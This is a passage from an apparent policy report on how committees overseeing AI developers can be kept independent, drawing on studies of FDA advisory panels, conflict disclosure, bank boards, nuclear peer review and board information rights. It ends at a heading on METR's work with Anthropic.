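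A better comparison is between members with ties and colleagues at the same meeting. In that comparison, members with any tie were 10% more likely to vote for the drug. Surprisingly, the effect was strongest, at 20%, among members with ties to a competitor. Members with ties to the drug's own maker appeared less likely to vote for it, but that estimate was based on 11 meetings and was too imprecise to mean much. Lurie and colleagues suggest that any industry tie may simply reflect a friendly attitude to industry. The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reported that supporters of the FDA took the study as proof that its conflict rules were working.

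Pham-Kanter used far more data in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), which covers 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only ties were to the drug's maker had about 1.5 times the odds of voting for it, compared with members without ties. Members who sat on that company's advisory board and no other had about five times the odds. If a member without ties had a 50% chance of voting for the drug, the chances for these two groups would be 60% and 83%. The Milbank Memorial Fund (2016), which publishes the journal in which the study appeared, stresses the more surprising result that members with ties to several companies showed no such bias.

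Experts with ties to several drug companies may be less biased toward any one of them because they don't depend on it. Another possible explanation is that companies compete for the most eminent experts, who care more about their reputations. It is also unclear whether financial ties cause favorable votes, because a company would naturally choose advisers who already like its drug. A later analysis, *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a consistent but weak link between conflicts and votes for approval when it used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. With a broader definition, the link was negative, and committee members' expertise explained their votes better than conflicts did.

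These studies suggest that financial ties usually have a small effect, but that a close relationship with a single company has a larger one. AI directors who own shares in the company they oversee have this closer kind of tie. An AI committee is also likely to be smaller than an FDA panel, which typically had about 13 voters in Lurie's data. On a committee of five, one biased vote can turn a 3–2 refusal into a 3–2 approval.

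The finding about several financial ties doesn't justify letting AI overseers hold shares in every major developer. Each FDA vote concerns one company's product, so a voter's holdings in that company and in its rivals may offset each other. An AI overseer with equal stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have no financial reason to favour one of them, but would still profit if overseers were lenient with all three.

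### What disclosure does to advice

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested disclosure, the mildest remedy, in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students guessed how much money was in several jars of coins. Each student saw the jars briefly from a distance and received advice from another student, who had examined them closely. The researchers paid some advisers when the guess was accurate and others when it was high. Only some of the students whose advisers were paid for high guesses knew about the arrangement.

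Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when their incentive was secret and about $24 when it was disclosed. Students who knew about the incentive discounted the advice, but not by enough. Disclosure raised the advice by $4 and the guesses by about $1.30, and students who were told of the incentive guessed less accurately and earned less than those who were not. The researchers thought that advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, and also felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned.

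Later experiments found another cause of the problem and some ways around it. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who heard about a conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they heard about the conflict from a third party or could decide in private. When Church and Kuang (2009) let clients punish advisers at some cost to themselves, disclosure reduced the bias. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers decline the conflict, and many did so once they knew they would have to disclose it.

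The dollar figures don't apply directly to boards, because guessing the contents of a jar for a stranger isn't much like sitting on a committee for years. But the pressure not to offend a colleague is probably stronger among people who know each other. Committee members should therefore learn about conflicts from the secretary before the meeting. The same pressure is another reason to have them write down their views before any discussion. The person who receives the declarations also needs the power to exclude a member with a conflict. Otherwise the other members will know about the conflict but can do little about it.

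### Paying overseers in shares

Large American companies usually pay directors partly in shares and expect them to keep the shares while they serve, on the theory that a director with nothing at stake may neglect the job. There is some evidence for this. Bhagat, Carey and Elson (1999) found that the boards of poorly performing companies were more likely to replace the chief executive if the outside directors owned more of the company's shares.

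Paying directors in shares is less effective when the danger builds up slowly or the harm falls on other people. Silicon Valley Bank paid its directors partly in shares, and they still failed to question the interest-rate risk that wiped those shares out. Beltratti and Stulz (2012) found that large banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did worse during the financial crisis. Their directors may have focused on what shareholders wanted before the crash.

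With AI, the bigger problem is harm to outsiders. Suppose a company worth $500 billion can release a model now or spend six more months on safety work, and an immediate release would add $10 billion to its value. The release also has a probability *p* of causing an accident that would cost shareholders $200 billion and everyone else $2 trillion. Shareholders gain on average if

10 > 200*p*, so *p* < 5%

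When outsiders' losses count too, the release is worthwhile only if

10 > 2,200*p*, so *p* < 0.45%

A director who considered only the value of her shares would accept a risk 11 times higher than she should. The gap is smaller if the accident would bankrupt the company. Shareholders could then lose at most $500 billion, so their limit would be 2%, while the right limit for everyone would be 0.4%. Customers may also benefit from an early release, which raises the level of risk worth taking, but in the original example they would have to gain $100 billion to justify the shareholders' limit of 5%.

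Directors who own shares watch for fraud, waste and products that don't work, because these hurt shareholders first, so an ordinary company director has good reason to own some. Members of a committee that decides whether a model is too dangerous to release have a different job. Like Anthropic's trustees, they should own no shares, and they should receive a cash fee that doesn't depend on the share price or the release date. A cash fee also ties members to the company financially, particularly those who earn more from the seat than from everything else, but members who don't need reappointment earn the same whether they approve or refuse a release. To keep members attentive, the company could pay them for days worked and publish the number of days.

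### Grants and cloud credits

Professors are obvious candidates for AI oversight, but many depend on AI companies for research money. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Abdalla and Abdalla found that more than half of the AI professors at four leading universities whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

A scientific panel advises the EU on enforcing the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), its experts can't be employees of an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. A research grant is normally a contract between the company and the university, so on a narrow reading a professor funded by one could still serve. The professor would have to declare the grant if a reasonable person might think it compromised their independence, and the Commission publishes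 the declarations. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties has warned about this route in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*.

Cloud credits are vouchers for computing time. A professor can't spend them as personal income, but they may determine which experiments his group can run and which papers his students can publish. A laboratory that costs $2 million a year to run and gets $500,000 of that in credits from Google stands to lose a quarter of its work if Google stops providing them. A conflict rule should value the credits at the price the laboratory would otherwise have paid and count them as a grant. It should ignore gifts to unrelated parts of the university, such as a new library, unless the professor had to raise the money.

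Conflict-of-interest rules need an exception for free access given for oversight. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations but has accepted free model access and computing credits. An evaluator can't test an unreleased model without access to it, and should not have to buy that access from the company it is testing. The exception should end with the evaluation, and credits left over for the evaluator's own research should be treated like any other grant.

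### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts in February 2026 to write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Governments may rely on their judgement of how dangerous AI is, although the experts can't approve or block a model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed an expert committee whose members had "no direct ties to either industry or government".

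The UN chose a milder remedy for its AI panel, whose members must disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. The United Nations' *FAQ* presents this disclosure and members' service in a personal capacity as the guarantee of their impartiality. It doesn't mention recusal or divestment. Disputes began on the day of the appointments, when Ukraine's representative objected that the expert nominated by Russia helped to manage a leading state-owned bank, which he called a potential conflict of interest (UNRIC, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*).

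The panel's first report, in July, named its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which gives away money made in the technology industry. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report gave no amounts or conditions for this funding and contained no declarations of individual members' interests. They said these omissions were not evidence of capture, but they wanted the UN to publish full declarations and set up a standing conflict-of-interest committee with rules on recusal. The European Medicines Agency already has a searchable database of its experts' disclosures. The article discloses that Dignum had served on the earlier UN body that recommended creating the panel.

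In September the news site Byline Times reported that the AI panel had ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN then acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, according to Ahmed's *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (2026).

A tie to a company's funder is weaker than a tie to the company, and its effect is harder to predict. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, is also co-president of LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit. Its early donors included Jaan Tallinn, who had led Anthropic's first large funding round. Tallinn gains if Anthropic prospers, but he has also campaigned for years for AI companies to slow down, so a member anxious to please him might be harder on the industry. If the panel only discloses such ties, readers have to judge their effects for 40 people. A standing committee could at least decide whether a member with such a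 donor should draft the pages that assess a company the donor has funded.

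## Whether overseers can be both expert and independent

A committee may have nobody left to appoint if it needs a machine-learning specialist but excludes shareholders in the company it oversees and professors who depend on the company's grants. Critics of strict conflict rules argue that this problem is widespread, because AI developers pay most of the people who understand frontier AI and the rules exclude people whom developers pay. In their view, strict rules fill committees with people who don't understand what they are approving, which is worse than having a few compromised experts. The FDA committee that backed the drug muraglitazar with no cardiologist present is a real example of missing expertise.

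### How many people the rules exclude

It is largely true that industry pays the experts. According to Stanford University's AI Index, about 71% of people who finished AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2022 took jobs in industry, and 20% went to universities. In 2011 the two shares were about equal. Companies also built nearly 90% of the notable AI models released in 2024, so someone who has never worked for a developer has probably never seen a frontier training run firsthand.

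But most of a committee's work doesn't require that experience. Of the fields a committee needs, only machine learning has its experts concentrated in AI companies. A biologist who has spent her career on pathogens, or a statistician who has served on drug-trial committees, may never have dealt with an AI developer. The shortage of independent experts affects one or two seats on each committee.

Conflict rules also leave more machine-learning experts than the argument suggests, though few of them have no ties at all.

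| Where they work | What they know best | Ties that often remain |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | How models learn, and why tests mislead | Grants, computing credits, consulting, students who want jobs at developers |
| Government institutes | Tests of unreleased models from several companies | Past jobs at developers, official duties that force recusal |
| Non-profit research groups | Evaluations and how they fail | Free access to models, donors who have invested in AI companies |
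| Nowhere in AI at present, after leaving a developer | How a company really trains and tests its models | Unsold shares, old friends, confidentiality agreements |

The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, and several of its early leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many non-profit groups depend on Coefficient Giving, the largest private funder of AI safety research, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. A rule against anyone whose employer has taken Moskovitz's money would exclude much of the non-profit field from the committee overseeing Anthropic.

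Former staff know the most about a company, but they can also have the most to lose by criticising it. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public. A former employee who still owns shares has the same financial interest in the company as a current employee, so a conflict-of-interest rule that covers only current jobs would leave out that interest.

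By a rough calculation, there may be just enough people who are both expert and independent. Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the field since 2022, estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety. The fractions that follow are guesses. Suppose half of the 600 work outside the developers, a fifth of those are senior enough for a committee, half of those have no serious tie to the company in question, and half of the remainder would accept. That leaves 15 people, and the six companies that signed the White House Accord would need 12 if each wanted two.

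The supply is therefore tight but probably sufficient, though a small change in the rules could create a shortage. If an extra rule about donors halved the pool again, it would leave seven or eight people for 12 seats. Auditors and governments also want to hire from the same group. However, the estimate of 600 omits thousands of academics and security engineers who don't describe their work as AI safety but could learn to question a safety report. A company that says it cannot find an independent expert should have to disclose whom it asked.

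### What happened at banks with expert boards

The argument against strict rules also assumes that a committee with more experts makes safer decisions, even if those experts have conflicts of interest. The banking crisis of 2007 to 2009 provides some evidence about this assumption, because hundreds of bank boards with different members faced the same shock.

Hau and Thum (2009), in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, examined the careers of 593 supervisory board members at Germany's 29 largest banks. These boards oversee separate boards of executives. Each member could score up to six points for experience in finance, such as having worked in a bank or in American financial markets. The average score was 1.51 at private banks and 0.39 at state-owned banks, where politicians and officials held many of the seats.

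Hau and Thum had figures for losses at 25 of these banks from the start of 2007 to September 2008. A one-standard-deviation increase in a board's financial experience was associated with losses 46% lower relative to assets. (The 46% is a change in logarithms expressed as a percentage, and the exact equivalent is about 37%.) Business degrees and general management experience made no significant difference.

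Twenty-five banks is a small sample, and financial experience explained only about 15% of the variation in losses. The state-owned banks had also earned thin profits for years, which gave managers a reason to buy risky American mortgage bonds whoever was on the board. Hau and Thum tried to isolate the board's effect by using only the differences in experience that state ownership and political appointments could predict, since a reckless chief executive can't choose which politicians join the board. The result held, but the method works only if state ownership affected losses solely through the board, which is doubtful.

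The German study has another weakness here, because Hau and Thum could not measure independence. They even gave members an extra expertise point for having worked in the same bank's trading or investment division. Some of the experts associated with smaller losses might therefore have failed an independence test.

American banks showed nearly the opposite pattern. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2010), in *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking*, measured the share of independent directors who were financial experts at between 193 and 322 financial firms a year from 2003 to 2008. The average was about a quarter. During the crisis, the stock of firms with one standard deviation more expertise fell by a further 5%, on top of an average fall of 40%. The link disappeared in the full sample once the researchers controlled for property lending and a few other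 exposures, but it persisted among the larger half of the firms.

Large banks with more financial experts on their boards also entered the crisis with less capital to absorb losses. The later version of the study, *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014), reports that before the crisis, banks with more expertise took more risk and performed slightly better. It found no sign that powerful chief executives had picked experts who would simply approve their plans.

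But this research used a broad definition of "expert" that included business professors, accountants and the finance chiefs of non-bank companies. Commercial bankers made up only 12% of the group, and a car maker's treasurer counted the same as someone who had managed a mortgage portfolio. Banks inclined to take risks may also have attracted directors from finance, and Minton and colleagues warn against interpreting their results as causal.

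### Independent boards and strong risk officers

*Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis* (Erkens, Hung and Matos, 2012) studied 296 large financial firms from 30 countries. Firms whose proportion of independent directors was ten percentage points higher had stock returns about four points lower between January 2007 and September 2008, when the average return was −29%. The lower returns seem to reflect these boards' decisions to raise more new capital during the crisis, which made their firms safer but cost existing shareholders money because share prices were so low. Without the 57 firms that had raised capital, the link between independence and lower returns was no longer significant.

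The study therefore gives little reason to doubt that independent directors can protect public safety. Firms that raised more capital were less likely to disappear from the stock market during the crisis, though the evidence for that was weaker. Independent boards had not taken detectably more risk before the crisis, and in the American data they had taken less. An AI committee that delayed a dangerous model might also look like a failure if judged by the share price.

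The researchers also used "independent" broadly, to cover every director who was not a full-time employee, so a chief executive could qualify the day after retiring. They didn't test anything like the stricter rules on shares and consulting.

The most encouraging results concern staff more than directors. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) built an index of the strength of risk management at 72 American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. Four of its six components measure the standing of the chief risk officer, including whether the bank has one, whether that person is an executive and how their pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two cover whether the board's risk committee has an independent director with experience in finance, and whether the committee meets more often than average.

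Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, measured as the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days. Over 1995 to 2010, the link between a higher score and lower tail risk held even when the researchers compared each bank with itself in other years. Caution could still explain some of this, since a bank that becomes more careful may promote its risk officer and cut its risks at the same time. Further tests suggest that caution is not the whole explanation, but Ellul and Yerramilli concede that its effect is very hard to separate from the risk officer's.

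Boards with more financial experience tended to have weaker risk functions, according to the same study. Directors who felt able to judge risks themselves may have seen less need for a powerful officer to do it. An AI company with a famous researcher on its safety committee could make the same mistake.

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required larger American banks to have board risk committees. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* reports that banks did not become less risky when they formed a committee only because of the law, but that banks that had already chosen to have one were less risky, especially if its members had more expertise in risk. Cautious banks probably form committees sooner, so their lower risk may be due more to their caution than to the committee.

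### Why expertise helped in one place and not another

Shareholders' incentives explain part of the difference between Germany and America. Take an invented bank with $100 of assets, of which $95 came from insured depositors and $5 from shareholders. It can make a safe investment or a risky one that has an even chance of success. Ignoring interest, the results are:

| Investment | Assets afterwards | Shareholders get | Deposit insurer pays |
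|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $102 | $7 | $0 |
| Risky, if it succeeds | $115 | $20 | $0 |
| Risky, if it fails | $85 | $0 | $10 |

The risky investment is worse overall because it leaves assets of $100 on average instead of $102. But on average, shareholders get $10 from it, compared with $7 from the safe one, while the insurer loses $5. A director who knows little about finance might reject the risky investment because it sounds dangerous. An expert who works for shareholders can see that they should want it. Minton and colleagues offer this as one explanation of their results. The other is that experts felt comfortable with complicated investments because they understood them.

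German state-owned banks seem to have had a different problem. Many of their board members had too little financial experience to recognise the danger in a complex mortgage bond. The state that owned a failed bank often had to pay for its rescue, so the owners had less to gain from a gamble. A board can accept too much risk because it doesn't understand the risk, or because it knows that others will bear the losses. Expertise solves the first problem but can make the second worse. Silicon Valley Bank's directors mostly had the first problem.

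This explanation doesn't fit every case. *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) found that expertise was associated with more risk and no better performance at 200 German regional cooperative banks from 2004 to 2009. Customers own these banks and have equal votes, so pressure from profit-seeking shareholders is an unlikely cause. Froneberg and colleagues suspect that entrepreneurs on the boards were overconfident.

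Most later research has favoured expertise. *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* (Hau, Radach and Thum, 2024) lists studies from many countries and concludes that the vast majority link competence to better performance, though it acknowledges that this isn't direct evidence of causation. The list omits the American study of independent experts and the study of German cooperatives. Many of the listed studies measure profits, which can rise because a bank is taking risks that haven't yet gone wrong.

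Fernandes and Fich studied 479 American banks and found that directors' experience within the bank was associated with higher returns and fewer bailouts during the financial crisis, while experience from elsewhere had no clear effect. If the same is true in AI, even an expert who joins an oversight committee will need a year or two to learn how a particular company works, which is an argument for long terms.

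Expert directors can serve outside interests as well as those of shareholders. Güner, Malmendier and Tate (2006), in *Financial Expertise of Directors*, found that when commercial bankers joined companies' boards, the companies borrowed more. The extra money went mostly to firms with good credit but poor investment opportunities, which are safe customers for a bank but have little use for a loan. Companies with investment bankers on the board issued more bonds and made worse acquisitions. Financial experts who didn't work for a financial institution had little effect.

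These results weaken the case for relaxing conflict rules to get more experts. That case assumes that a conflicted expert will use what she knows to protect the public, but her knowledge also helps her find reasons for the decision she prefers. An AI researcher with $5 million in company shares can spot a flawed safeguard test faster than a lawyer, but can also produce a better argument that the flaw doesn't matter. The other members would find that argument hard to answer.

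### Rare catastrophes

The bank studies are limited as evidence about AI because, although they include thousands of directors and hundreds of firms, they cover only one crisis, which began in American mortgages. Boards that did well in 2008 may have overseen banks with less exposure to property, and the next crisis may come from other assets those banks hold. Ellul and Yerramilli also measure tail risk by the worst 5% of trading days, or about 13 days a year. Those are ordinary bad days, so a bank could do well on the measure every year until it collapsed.

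AI companies offer even less to count. Suppose that good overseers halve a company's chance of causing a catastrophe from 1% a year to 0.5%, and that researchers follow six companies with good overseers and six without for ten years. There is about a 40% chance that they would see no catastrophe at all:

0.995⁶⁰ × 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.40

An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level would require roughly 4,700 company-years of data in each group, which six companies would take almost 800 years to produce.

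Catastrophes are too rare to prove that one kind of committee is better than another. Smaller failures, such as safeguards that outsiders break within a month of a committee's approval, are common enough for researchers to compare, but a committee that is good at catching them may not be good at preventing a disaster. For the worst risks, the choice of overseers has to rest mainly on reasoning about incentives and on how overseers behave in other fields.

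### Experts who advise but don't vote

A committee can hear an expert who has a conflict of interest without giving her a vote. She might answer written questions, present her view and leave before the members discuss it. FDA advisory committees, for example, have long had a non-voting member who represents industry.

Members advised by a non-voting expert still have to judge what she tells them. If none of them understands machine learning, her advice may decide the matter even though she has no vote. The arrangement works best when it adds to the members' own expertise, with at least one voting member who knows enough to cross-examine her. It also helps to hear two experts with opposing interests, such as a company engineer and a researcher who has publicly criticised the company.

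### Former staff after a cooling-off period

Former employees could join a committee once they have sold their shares and been away from the company for a fixed time. But their knowledge goes out of date quickly, and after a three-year wait like the one stock exchanges require, much of what a former engineer knows about the company could no longer be true.

However, people can keep working in the field during a cooling-off period. Between leaving OpenAI in 2021 and joining its foundation's board, Christiano founded a non-profit research group and worked for the US government. A year spent testing models for a government institute is better preparation than a year out of the field, and a company could reasonably accept a shorter wait from someone who has had such a job. The requirement to sell shares should be stricter, because old loyalties may fade during a cooling-off period, but a shareholder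 has a financial interest in the company until she sells.

### Full-time members

Most directors have other jobs, which cause many conflicts of interest. A company could instead pay one or two committee members to work full time, with no outside employment, for a single term of perhaps five years. These members would have time to read full test reports and keep up with a field that changes between quarterly meetings.

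Leading AI researchers can earn millions of dollars a year from developers, so replacing that income would be expensive. The member would also depend on the seat for her whole income. Limiting her to a single term would remove the fear of not being reappointed, but she would then have to think about her next job, and the most likely employers are AI companies. A ban on working for them afterwards would deter younger candidates unless the company also paid her while it lasted, under a contract that managers couldn't cancel. Late-career researchers would mind the ban less.

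Full-time members may also come to think like the people they see every day. Part-time members can correct for this, so a committee should probably have both.

### Peers from other companies

Many of the experts who review American nuclear plants work for other power companies. Operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. A team of INPO staff and experienced people from other plants visits each plant about every two years. A shift supervisor from Georgia can tell within a few days whether a control room in Ohio is well run. She doesn't work for the plant's owner, and she will go back to her own job whatever she reports.

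Peer reviewers might go easy on a plant whose staff could later review theirs. INPO has had two defences against this. Operators have a strong interest in exposing a careless operator, because they know that one serious accident could turn the public against every reactor in the country. INPO also rates each plant, and the industry's insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums. The ratings and reports are confidential, which encourages frankness but prevents the public from checking whether the reviews are any good.

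AI companies also have some shared interest in preventing disasters, because a disaster caused by one of them would probably bring tough laws for all. But power companies traditionally sold electricity in separate regions and lost little by sharing better maintenance methods, whereas OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete for the same customers. A Google engineer who spends two weeks with OpenAI's training records will take what she learned back to Google, and she might have a competitive reason to recommend that OpenAI delay a release. Competition law is another obstacle, since regulators may be suspicious when rivals discuss the timing of each other's products.

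The companies can still review the parts of each other's work that reveal few secrets. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's models and published the results. They used models already on the market, so neither had to disclose how it trained them. Peers could also inspect defences against theft, where companies face the same attackers and have less to gain from copying each other. For unreleased models and training methods, a permanent body like INPO could restrict confidential material to its own staff, who would remove any secrets from their questions before asking peers for advice.

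### A technical staff for the committee

A committee could also hire its own small technical staff, perhaps five people who repeat calculations, read raw test results and tell members which questions to ask. Ellul and Yerramilli's results suggest that a strong risk office is valuable, but a chief risk officer is part of management. The committee's staff should instead answer to the committee's chair, who would hire and promote them and set their pay.

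This eases the shortage of experts, because staff don't need the seniority or reputation of a committee member. A talented researcher five years out of university could do the job. If she once worked for the company, she could sell her shares before starting, and the chair could keep her off projects she helped build.

The committee may come to depend on its staff as other boards depend on management, so its members still need technical literacy. If most of the staff expect their next job to be in the company's research division, they will also hesitate to embarrass the people who run it. Barring staff from moving there for a year or two after leaving the committee would help, though some good candidates would turn down the committee job because of it.

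## Information rights

A committee's technical staff can recalculate a failure rate only if somebody gives them the test results. Managers control most of what reaches a board, and they can mislead it without saying anything false. They can report an average and leave out the worst case, or send 400 pages the night before a meeting. They can also describe one plan so thoroughly that nobody thinks to ask about another. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013) read the board minutes of 11 companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. Managers offered directors only one option on 99% of the issues discussed. Directors asked for more information on 8% of the issues and disagreed with the chief executive on 2.5%.

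An expert may notice that a page is missing, but her expertise doesn't give her the right to see it. Her independence can even make managers less willing to show it to her.

### Why managers tell a tough board less

Adams and Ferreira (2007) set out the problem in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*. Their model starts from the fact that most boards both advise the chief executive and monitor them. It runs in four steps:

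1. Shareholders choose a board, which can be friendly to management or independent of it.
2. The chief executive knows things about the company that the board doesn't, and decides whether to share them.
3. The board decides how hard to monitor. It tries harder when it is well informed, because it then has a better chance of improving on the chief executive's choice.
4. If the monitoring succeeds, the board makes the decision. Otherwise the chief executive makes it, with whatever advice the board can give.

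The chief executive wants good advice but also wants to stay in control. She therefore shares what she knows only if

value of better advice > increase in the chance of being overruled × cost of being overruled

Suppose that better advice gains her 10 points and being overruled loses her 40. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Board | Chance it overrules her if uninformed | Chance if informed | Expected cost of sharing | What she does |
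|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 5% | 20% | 15% × 40 = 6 | Shares |
| Tough | 10% | 50% | 40% × 40 = 16 | Withholds |

The friendly board overrules her 20% of the time and the tough board only 10%, because the tough board lacks the information it would need to overrule her more often. Shareholders who want a check on management could do better with the friendly board.

Evidence from real companies is mixed. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) studied American companies that new rules forced to add outside directors. Performance improved at companies that outsiders could easily learn about, such as those followed by many stock analysts, and worsened at those that were hard to understand. A frontier AI developer surely belongs in the second group. However, Armstrong, Core and Guay (2014) found that companies became more transparent to investors when rules forced them to appoint a majority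 of independent directors. Managers can adapt to a tougher board by giving it more information, at least when they expect the board to stay.

A safety committee's main job is to monitor, so it has less advice to offer managers than the boards in the model do. Managers therefore gain little by confiding in it and have a strong incentive to tell it as little as they can.

### When access is a right

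An enforceable right to information takes away the chief executive's choice in the second step. In the example, the tough board would then see everything and overrule her half the time, so shareholders could have a board that is both tough and informed.

Directors of Delaware corporations, which include Anthropic and OpenAI, can already inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to their job, and can go to court if managers refuse. Trustees, outside auditors and board observers generally have only the rights a contract gives them, as the chair of OpenAI's safety committee does under the company's agreement with California.

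A right to inspect records is limited because a director has to know what to ask for. Managers who expect an inspection can also keep awkward matters out of the records by discussing them by phone, and if nobody ran a test, there are no results to inspect. Overseers therefore need to receive some information without requesting it, to be able to question people, and to have money to commission work of their own.

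Under the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, a bank's risk committee decides the nature, amount, format and frequency of the risk information it receives. A committee with that power can require the worst result of every test, in the same format each month, so that a missing figure is easy to notice.

### Channels that bypass managers

Drug trials give overseers the best access. In many trials, neither patients nor their doctors know who is getting the new drug. FDA guidance from 2006 recommends that a statistician independent of the people running the trial prepare the comparison of the two groups and present it to the data monitoring committee. The sponsor can attend an open session on matters such as enrolment, but leaves before the committee discusses the comparison. Until the trial ends, the committee normally knows more about the drug's effects than the sponsor's managers.

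An AI company can't hide its own model from its managers, but it could have an outside tester send its findings to the committee and to management on the same day, so that nobody can soften them before the committee sees them.

The chief risk officer of a large American bank must report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, and must tell the committee about weaknesses in risk management. In the EU, the law gives a bank's head of risk some protection by requiring the approval of the board's outside members for their removal. A reporting line is of little use if the officer and the committee never talk frankly. Silicon Valley Bank's risk committee could have met its chief risk officer in private but did not.

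Boards of nuclear operators hear from the company's own oversight staff and from outside reviewers. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the operators' peer-review body, visits American plants, and the World Association of Nuclear Operators organises similar visits around the world. INPO's reviewers usually brief the operator's chief executive in person, so a plant manager can't edit the findings first.

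### Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had most of these channels, but boric acid still ate a hole in its reactor lid. When workers found the hole in March 2002, it was about the size of an American football, and less than a centimetre of stainless steel was holding back the reactor's cooling water.

There had been plenty of signs. From 1999, rust and boric acid clogged the filters on monitors that sampled the air around the reactor. Staff who had once changed the filters monthly were eventually changing them about every two days. In 2000, photographs taken during a refuelling shutdown showed rust-coloured deposits running down from the lid. Workers removed some of the deposits and restarted the reactor with part of the lid still covered.

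The plant's quality assurance auditors were supposed to check the engineers' work independently. Their report on that shutdown praised the engineers' "noteworthy persistence" in making sure the lid was thoroughly clean. A review board that relied on this audit would have had no reason to ask about the lid.

In August 2001, after operators had found cracks at similar reactors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requested details of past inspections. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, concealed in its answers how much of the reactor's lid the deposits had hidden from its inspectors. The commission's staff had drafted an order to shut the reactor by the end of the year, but agreed to let it run until mid-February. In 2006 FirstEnergy admitted that employees had knowingly misled the commission, and agreed to pay $28 million.

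The company's false answers don't fully excuse its regulator. The commission's inspector general found that one of its inspectors at the plant had received a company report about the deposits in 2000 and hadn't followed it up. The auditors and the commission relied on statements that the lid had been inspected and cleaned. Two simple requests might have exposed the problem: one for every photograph from the last inspection, with the uninspected areas marked, and one for an explanation of where the rust that kept filling the filters was coming from.

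For an AI committee, the equivalent of the photographs is the raw record of a safety test, and the equivalent of "we cleaned the lid" is an assurance such as "We tested the filter thoroughly".

### What OpenAI's board knew

According to Stokel-Walker, OpenAI's directors said they dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 because he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave the public almost no details at the time, and much of what is now known comes from people with a stake in the dispute.

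Helen Toner, one of the outside directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said that Altman hadn't told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

The journalist Keach Hagey (2025) reported a more specific example. In late 2022 Altman told the board that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the records and found that the panel had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. The outside directors heard about that test when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting.

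In October 2025, Ilya Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had written a 52-page memo to the outside directors accusing Sam Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, and had sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked some of the claims with the other people involved. He testified that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

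Altman's defenders dispute the claim that the board was deceived. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, wrote in *The Economist* that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". They described ChatGPT as a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months, which would make its launch less obviously a matter for the board. OpenAI's law firm, WilmerHale, interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also criticised the directors for acting without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

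Neither side is neutral, because Toner was defending her own decision, and Taylor and Summers had overseen the review that cleared the chief executive they now worked with. OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's findings, so outsiders can't check the findings against the documents.

The board had poor sources of information whether Toner or Altman's defenders are right. By Toner's account, outside directors learned about major safety matters from social media and a chance conversation. Altman's defenders say the directors removed a chief executive based on one colleague's screenshots, which nobody had properly checked. A small investigative staff and a routine way to interview employees would have helped in either case, by documenting the charges or showing that they were wrong. The GPT-4 approvals are the clearest example, because one request for records settled what the panel had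 approved.

### METR at Anthropic

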